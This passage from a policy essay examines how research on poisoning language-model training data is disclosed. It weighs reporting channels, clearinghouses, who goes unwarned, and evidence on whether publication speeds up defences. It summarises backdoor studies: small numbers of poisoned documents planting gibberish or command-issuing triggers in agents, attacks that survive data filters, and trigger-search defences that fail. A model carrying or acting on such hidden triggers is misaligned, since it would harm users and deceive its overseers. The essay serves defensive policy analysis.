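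FLARE-AI also groups data poisoning with traditional security flaws and prepares the details needed for an entry in CVE, the older catalogue of software flaws. An entry is useful if someone has poisoned a particular dataset or model, since users can look it up and avoid that dataset or model. The catalogue is less suited to the discovery that models in general can learn a backdoor from a few hundred pages, because there is no faulty product or version to list.

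Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI gets more flaws reported or fixed. As with email, FLARE-AI depends on someone at each company reading the reports.

### A clearinghouse for AI flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to narrow their confidentiality agreements now. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could tell governments and other affected companies about a jailbreak. They could also describe their work publicly in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

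Later, they want an independent clearinghouse to handle reports for the whole industry. It would

- accept reports all year and check who sent them,
- grade each one on a common scale, with help from outside specialists,
- notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and
- help the finder publish afterwards, pay a reward from money the companies provide, and publish statistics on how quickly they fix flaws.

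A clearinghouse could use the FLARE-AI form, but it would also judge reports and negotiate publication dates. Both would help a university team that has developed a poisoning attack, because the team may not know which developers are at risk and has little power to make them answer. Notifying all the developers at once would also prevent the company on a joint team from getting a long head start over its competitors.

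The proposal is for jailbreaks. A version for poisoning would need specialists who check training experiments as well as a model's answers, and an embargo with a fixed end date. The clearinghouse would collect attacks that nobody has fixed, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues raise the same concern about any central store of flaws, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not keep reports. Funding from the companies could also make the clearinghouse reluctant to embarrass them, although a fixed contribution from each would reduce that problem.

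A wider warning is also more likely to leak. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the attack during the embargo. The chance that it stays secret is then 94% with six recipients, but only 67% with forty. A leak would mostly bring publication forward, since the team will publish the poisoning attack in a few weeks anyway, whereas leaking a software flaw before it is patched could be disastrous. The team can reduce the damage further by telling most recipients only that the attack exists and what data to check. It therefore has less reason than a software researcher to keep the list of recipients short.

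In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group led by Nvidia with over 120 member organisations, published a related proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Organisations would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would promptly notify others affected. Reviews would cover a system's suppliers as well as the model, so they could include training data, and no single company would control the findings. The proposal was a draft open for comment, and the exchange was not yet operating. It is meant for incidents, so a developer that found planted pages in its data could probably use it, but a team that had only shown an attack in the laboratory might not qualify.

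### Who would not hear

The Forum only partly covers developers who release their models for anyone to download. Meta is a member, but many smaller groups that publish such models are not. Other people fine-tune the downloaded copies and publish the results, so even the original developer cannot list everyone who needs a warning. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that people who run reporting programmes now have to consider these uncontrolled copies. A notice to the original developer would help with its next model but might not reach people using the models it has already released.

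Dataset maintainers are easier to find but have even fewer formal channels. They belong to the Forum only if they work for a member company, and a programme that rewards attacks on finished products is of little use to them. A finder who knows who owns a dataset can still write to the owner directly, as Carlini and colleagues did.

Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models and datasets, could help warn both groups. It helped develop FLARE-AI, and Piao and colleagues count it among the nine companies most open to reports of AI flaws, including new kinds. It could pass a warning to the owners of the models and datasets on its site, or put a notice where people download them. It has not publicly promised to do either for poisoning attacks.

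Developers in rival countries are the least likely to be warned. The Forum's members are all American, and Meserole described the copying of American models by foreign rivals as a security threat. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that cites Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting such copying by Chinese companies. The post is a weak source, but if it is right, one of the few specific uses of the channel that are publicly known was to defend against companies that would also need a warning about poisoning.

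Researchers abroad can also face obstacles when they try to warn American developers. Of the policies that mention AI flaws, 38% restrict who may take part, often by excluding people from certain countries or those subject to export controls. A researcher in an excluded country who found an attack on an American model might have no official way to report it or collect a reward. Longpre and colleagues consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and acknowledge that FLARE-AI needs advice from elsewhere.

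A finder can still write directly to a Chinese developer or go through CERT/CC, which accepts reports about any company's systems. Huawei, for example, has a reporting policy, though Piao and colleagues found nothing in it about AI. It is worth trying because a poisoned model can harm its users wherever they live, and pages planted on the open web may end up in datasets in several countries. But an American company would first need legal advice on export controls, and a state institute would probably need its government's approval. Either could take longer than a short embargo, so many of these developers will probably learn of the attack when the paper comes out.

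## Does joint publication speed up defences?

Souly and colleagues expected their paper to motivate defenders. Whether it did depends on three separate claims: a warning gets a flaw fixed sooner than silence does, publication gets it fixed sooner than a private warning does, and a finding has more effect when a company and a state institute publish it jointly. Experience with software flaws gives strong support for private warnings and fairly good support for publication, at least where a vendor can write a patch. There is very little evidence that publishing jointly increases the effect.

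### How publication affects patch times

A vendor can rarely repair a flaw it hasn't heard of, so a private warning is almost by definition better than silence if the recipient can act on it. The best example among attacks on training is a 2023 warning, after which six of ten image datasets adopted checks. After other private warnings, OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day and the screening of DNA orders improved. All three improvements apparently came before the public knew about the flaws, but the recipients may have hurried because they expected publication.

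In software, publishing a flaw seems to make vendors patch it sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They found that once a flaw became public, its vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor's chance of releasing a patch were the same every day, that increase would cut an average wait of 100 days to about 40.

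But the researchers could not choose at random which flaws became public. People may publish a flaw early because it is easy to find or because attackers are already using it, and vendors would hurry to fix such a flaw anyway.

Project Zero's records show how quickly vendors fix flaws when they know that publication is coming. Schoen (2022), writing for the team, reviewed 376 flaws it had reported between 2019 and 2021 under its 90-day deadline. Vendors had fixed 351 by then. Of the fixed flaws in Schoen's breakdown by vendor, 84% had a patch within 90 days and another 10% within a 14-day grace period. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021.

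Project Zero's deadline looks effective, because many fixes had taken more than six months when its researchers let vendors choose the date. But Schoen had no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, and warned that the samples were small and that the team's choice of targets could shift the averages.

That warning matters for the improvement after 2019. If every vendor had been as slow in 2021 as in 2019, the average would still have fallen by about three days, because the team reported a different mix of flaws. Another seven or eight days of the fall came from a catch-all group of vendors with few reports each, and Schoen thinks new research targets may explain that group's improvement. Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux together accounted for only about four days.

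Schoen also suspects that vendors act faster on Project Zero's reports because they know the team will publish, a threat that a joint team could hardly make to one of its own members.

Users are safe only once they have the patch, and publication may do less to speed up its delivery. For flaws in Chrome, Firefox and WebKit (the engine in Apple's browser), developers took about nine days on average to write a patch and another 37 to release it. A filter against poisoned documents takes longer to protect users because a company has to train a new model first.

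### How publication affects attacks

Publication also helps attackers, and several studies have tried to measure by how much. In a post for LSE Business Review, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra summarise their 2015 study of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws published immediately with flaws first reported privately. Attacks on the immediately published flaws started sooner and spread further among the firms, but also ended sooner. The total number of attacks was about the same for both groups.

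Ransbotham and Mitra infer that immediate publication also got countermeasures in place sooner, since attackers abandon a method that has stopped working. If so, only half of their result would apply to a poisoning attack with no known defence, because attacks would start sooner but no countermeasure would end them early.

Patches can attract attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006) that, on average, flaws with a patch drew more attacks than secret flaws or published flaws without one. When a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had published, attacks spiked and then gradually declined, presumably because the patch showed attackers where to look. Attacks decreased when the flaw was already public before the patch. A published filter for training data could cause a similar spike if poisoners can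 study what it misses.

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) report a much larger increase in attacks after publication. They searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew of them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After publication, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to about 100,000.

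That figure is less alarming than it seems, because Bilge and Dumitras counted different malicious files, and one attacker can produce many variants of the same file. Their sample also contains only flaws that attackers had found first. A joint team usually hopes it has found an attack before anyone else, and the sample cannot show what happens after publication in that case.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that about 23% of the exploited flaws the security company recorded in the first half of 2026 showed signs of attack on or before the day their CVE entry appeared, down from 29% in 2025. Evidence of attacks on the rest came later, which fits the idea that publication helps attackers. But secret attacks are easier to miss, so the true share of early attacks may be higher.

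All these researchers could count attacks because security software on the target computers logs them. No comparable software flags a poisoned page when someone posts it, and the damage may appear only after a developer has trained a model on it. There is therefore far less evidence about whether the 2025 study encouraged poisoning.

### Research that followed the October 2025 study

Researchers soon cited the joint study in work on both attacks and defences. The largest contribution to defence is a collection of about 800 backdoored models, which *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released in July. The models have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and researchers can use each one to test whether they can find a trigger that someone else planted.

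In the *ToxScreen* tests, the defender can inspect the model and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and doesn't know the trigger. Three methods that use the model's internal calculations to search for a trigger never found one and produced general jailbreaks instead. A cruder method tried thousands of words and word fragments and ranked them by how often each one set off the behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

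That success is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had put the true trigger on their list of about 24,000 candidates, and a real defender couldn't be sure the list contained it. If the trigger were a pair of tokens from a list that long, a defender would have to try about 576 million combinations, and Hughes and colleagues tested each candidate on about 150 prompts. Their more practical finding is that some poisoned models become unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which an auditor could treat as a warning sign without knowing the trigger.

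*ToxScreen* does not test the joint study's main finding, because poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data, and 10% for most of the models. Hughes and colleagues cite the joint study as background, to show that poisoning is a danger worth detecting. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026), which is about removing triggers that the defender doesn't know, also cites the joint study.

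*Phantom Transfer*, from February 2026, is mainly an attack paper. Draganov and colleagues poisoned training data to make models favour a chosen person, country or religion. The attack still worked against 11 defences that inspect or alter training data, including one in which another model rewrote every answer in the dataset. They also checked the joint study's result, which did not hold for this attack. Success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 among 6,000.

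This helps defenders because it suggests that adding trusted data would weaken this kind of attack, even though doing so did little against the gibberish backdoor. It also shows a benefit of publishing a result that others can test, since a developer who had read only the joint study might have wrongly assumed that dilution never works.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) examines whether planted text survives the filters between the open web and a training dataset, a question the joint team had left open. It cites the joint team's study as a reason to think that a small amount of planted text could be enough to poison a model if it does survive. It also reports that Wikipedia, the target of earlier work, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern dataset. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes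 the July paper as finding that planted content can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines.

The October 2026 paper by Hu's team demonstrated an attack closer to practical use than anything in the joint study. The researchers pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this further training. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing the trigger, which was ordinary-looking text. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so for 13.1%. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

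The attack clearly needed far more documents to work well than the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish. For a less effective type of trigger, Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, a two-hundredth of the original amount. The largest agent then issued the command for 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% with the original amount. Each figure comes from a single training run. The team didn't test whether the number of documents required stays constant as the dataset grows.

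Souly's team defended publication partly by arguing that their paper showed no attack that worked from start to finish and survived realistic later training. A year later, two of the team's members, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, helped publish an attack, with its code, that covers most of the process, from a poisoned dataset to a working agent. It does not cover getting the poisoned documents into a developer's dataset.

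The joint study seems to have influenced the advice Hu and colleagues give to defenders. They cite its near-constant number of poisoned documents when they explain that a filter would have to catch almost all of them. They therefore recommend watching what an agent does, for example by running it in a restricted environment or asking a person to confirm risky commands. Companies can do this without waiting for a better filter.

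### Testing defences against a small dose

A defence against the attack in the joint study has to work when there are only a few hundred poisoned documents and the defender doesn't know how many. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026) reports a test of standard filters on a similarly small number, with 100 poisoned examples, designed to extract proprietary data, mixed into 5,040 harmless ones. Most versions of the filters caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best version missed more than half.

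The researchers set these filters to flag 2% of the examples, which was about the true share of poison. This gave the filters an advantage, because a real defender wouldn't know that share. The share would also be thousands of times smaller in a pretraining dataset like the joint study's largest, where a filter that flagged 2% of the documents would discard about three million to catch 250 poisoned ones.

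*TraceGuard* (2026), also from September, filters datasets of images with captions. It estimates from the data how much to discard, so users don't have to guess. In tests on 19 attack configurations, it suppressed varied attacks while keeping much more clean data than some competing defences. But it can discard harmless examples from a dataset with no poison in it, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem. It also may not work as well on web text.

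Another defence, *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), came out only two months after the joint study. It reports detecting at least 98.3% of backdoors across 15 pretrained language models. It addresses attackers who upload a compromised model for others to download and fine-tune, which is a different threat from planted web pages. Given the amount of testing involved, the work probably began well before October, but a simple count of defence papers published after the joint study would still include it.

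### What the citations can show

Later papers cite the joint study often enough to show that researchers noticed it. It is much harder to tell whether they would have done the same work without it, and some of them seem not to have read it closely. Draganov and colleagues say it shows that a small number of samples compromises frontier models, but its pretraining experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues credit it, together with Zhang's earlier paper, with showing that pretraining backdoors survive later training, but none of the joint study's 72 models went through such training.

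Publication dates can also mislead. Hu and colleagues list a 2026 conference paper by Wassim Bouaziz and others as follow-up work to the joint study by Souly and colleagues, but that study had already cited what is apparently an earlier version of the paper.

The research teams also overlap. Carlini and Rando worked on both the joint study and the agent attack, and Andrew Draganov worked on both *Phantom Transfer* and *ToxScreen*. Researchers who already specialise in poisoning would probably have kept studying it even if the joint team had not published. A team that had never worked on poisoning and named the study as its reason for starting would be better evidence of influence.

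Attack research followed as readily as defence research. This may be fine, because defenders need realistic attacks to test against, and both *Phantom Transfer* and the agent paper give them useful advice. But the authors' prediction was about defences. If the joint study brought forward a working agent backdoor by a year and a working filter by a month, it would have helped attackers more, even though a list of the research it inspired would include both papers.

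Evidence about real attacks is just as hard to interpret. Poison Fountain, which was reportedly influenced by Anthropic's paper, is the clearest link between published research and an attempt to poison models. But its organisers used a different method, and nobody has shown that they damaged a model. In software, Ransbotham and Mitra could compare attacks on immediately published flaws with attacks on flaws that finders had reported privately. The joint study can't be compared in this way because there is no known poisoning finding of similar importance that a team kept secret for a year or two and then revealed.

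### Does the joint name add anything?

The closest evidence again comes from software. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that vendors patched flaws faster when CERT/CC had disclosed them. CERT/CC had government funding, so vendors may have taken a flaw more seriously when a quasi-official body disclosed it. But they may also have patched faster because CERT/CC turns down minor flaws and has long-standing contacts with vendors. CERT/CC also passed on other people's findings, whereas a state institute on a joint team helps make the findings.

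The partnership may have helped defenders by making the expensive 2025 experiment possible, in which case it deserves credit for the finding. Even so, defenders might have reacted the same way to an identical paper from Anthropic alone.

The agent paper is the closest comparison to the joint study that did not involve a state institute. Researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and several universities wrote it. If developers respond to it as quickly as they did to the joint study, that would suggest that AISI's name made little difference. It is too early to tell, and differences between the papers would make the result harder to interpret. The agent attack is more dangerous, which should lead more people to work on defences, while the joint study had a simpler and more surprising main finding.

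The joint team also withheld its code, while the team without a state institute published code for a more harmful attack. AISI may have encouraged caution, or the joint team may have withheld the code because its fine-tuning data contained harmful answers. One pair of papers isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. But if state institutes do make teams more cautious, joint papers might give defenders less material to work with, which would slow them down.

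### A study that could settle the matter

A useful study would test each claim with its own comparison and say in advance what result would count against it.

| Claim | What to compare | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A private warning beats silence | Dataset maintainers who get early notice of an attack, and similar ones who learn of it from the paper | Both groups repair their datasets equally quickly |
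| Publication beats a private warning | Findings that teams publish at once, and similar ones that they publish after six months' private notice | Tested defences arrive no sooner after immediate publication |
| A joint name adds something | Findings from joint teams, and similar ones from a company, institute or university alone | Tested defences arrive no sooner after joint findings |

Ideally, teams would choose at random which findings to publish immediately. Outside reviewers would first exclude any finding that was clearly dangerous either to publish immediately or to hold back, so the results would apply only to moderately risky attacks like the gibberish backdoor. Teams could also notify dataset maintainers in random order over a few weeks, which would provide several observations from a single finding without leaving anyone uninformed for long.

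The main difficulty is the number of findings. Suppose defences arrive r times as fast in one group as in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a study with two equal groups needs about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln r)²

findings that eventually get a defence. If the effect were as large as the one that Arora, Krishnan and colleagues measured for software patches, with r at 2.5, the study would need 38 such findings. It would need 66 if r were 2, and 191 if r were 1.5. Joint findings about attacks on training are so rare that a randomised study of joint names would take many years.

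Researchers could start sooner by matching each joint finding with several from single organisations. The matched findings should date from the same few months and describe attacks that target the same stage of training and do similar harm. People who judge the matches should see descriptions of the findings without the authors' names, although they would probably recognise a famous paper. Researchers should also track defences against jailbreaks over the same period. If those appear faster too, the whole field may be speeding up.

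**Time to the first tested defence** should run from the day the team confirms its finding. Counting from publication would leave out any months a joint team spent waiting for a company and a government to approve the paper. A defence should count only if people outside the original team have tested it against the published number of poisoned documents without knowing the trigger, tried to get around the defence, and reported how much clean data it discards. For the joint study, this means a test with 250 poisoned documents in a full-sized pretraining dataset.

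**Time to adoption** is harder to observe, because developers may not want to reveal which defences they use. Researchers could choose a fixed list of developers and record when half of them report a check for the attack in their system cards, the safety reports published with new models. They could ask the others in confidence. Official guidance recommending the defence would also be useful evidence, though weaker than evidence that developers use it.

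**Attacks seen** could include planted pages in public web crawls. For the gibberish backdoor, someone could start now by searching crawls from before and after October 2025 for the published trigger followed by random text, excluding copies of the paper and news articles about it. A rise in matches would show that people were trying the attack, but not that any model had learned it. Finding no matches would be only mildly reassuring, because the search would miss poison that looks like ordinary prose.

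The case for joint publication would be weak if defences arrived no sooner after joint findings than after similar findings from one organisation. It would be weaker still if approvals also delayed the joint teams' papers. The most damaging result, which more defence papers would not make up for, would be that attackers regularly used methods from joint papers before developers had adopted a defence, and did so more often than with methods from other papers.
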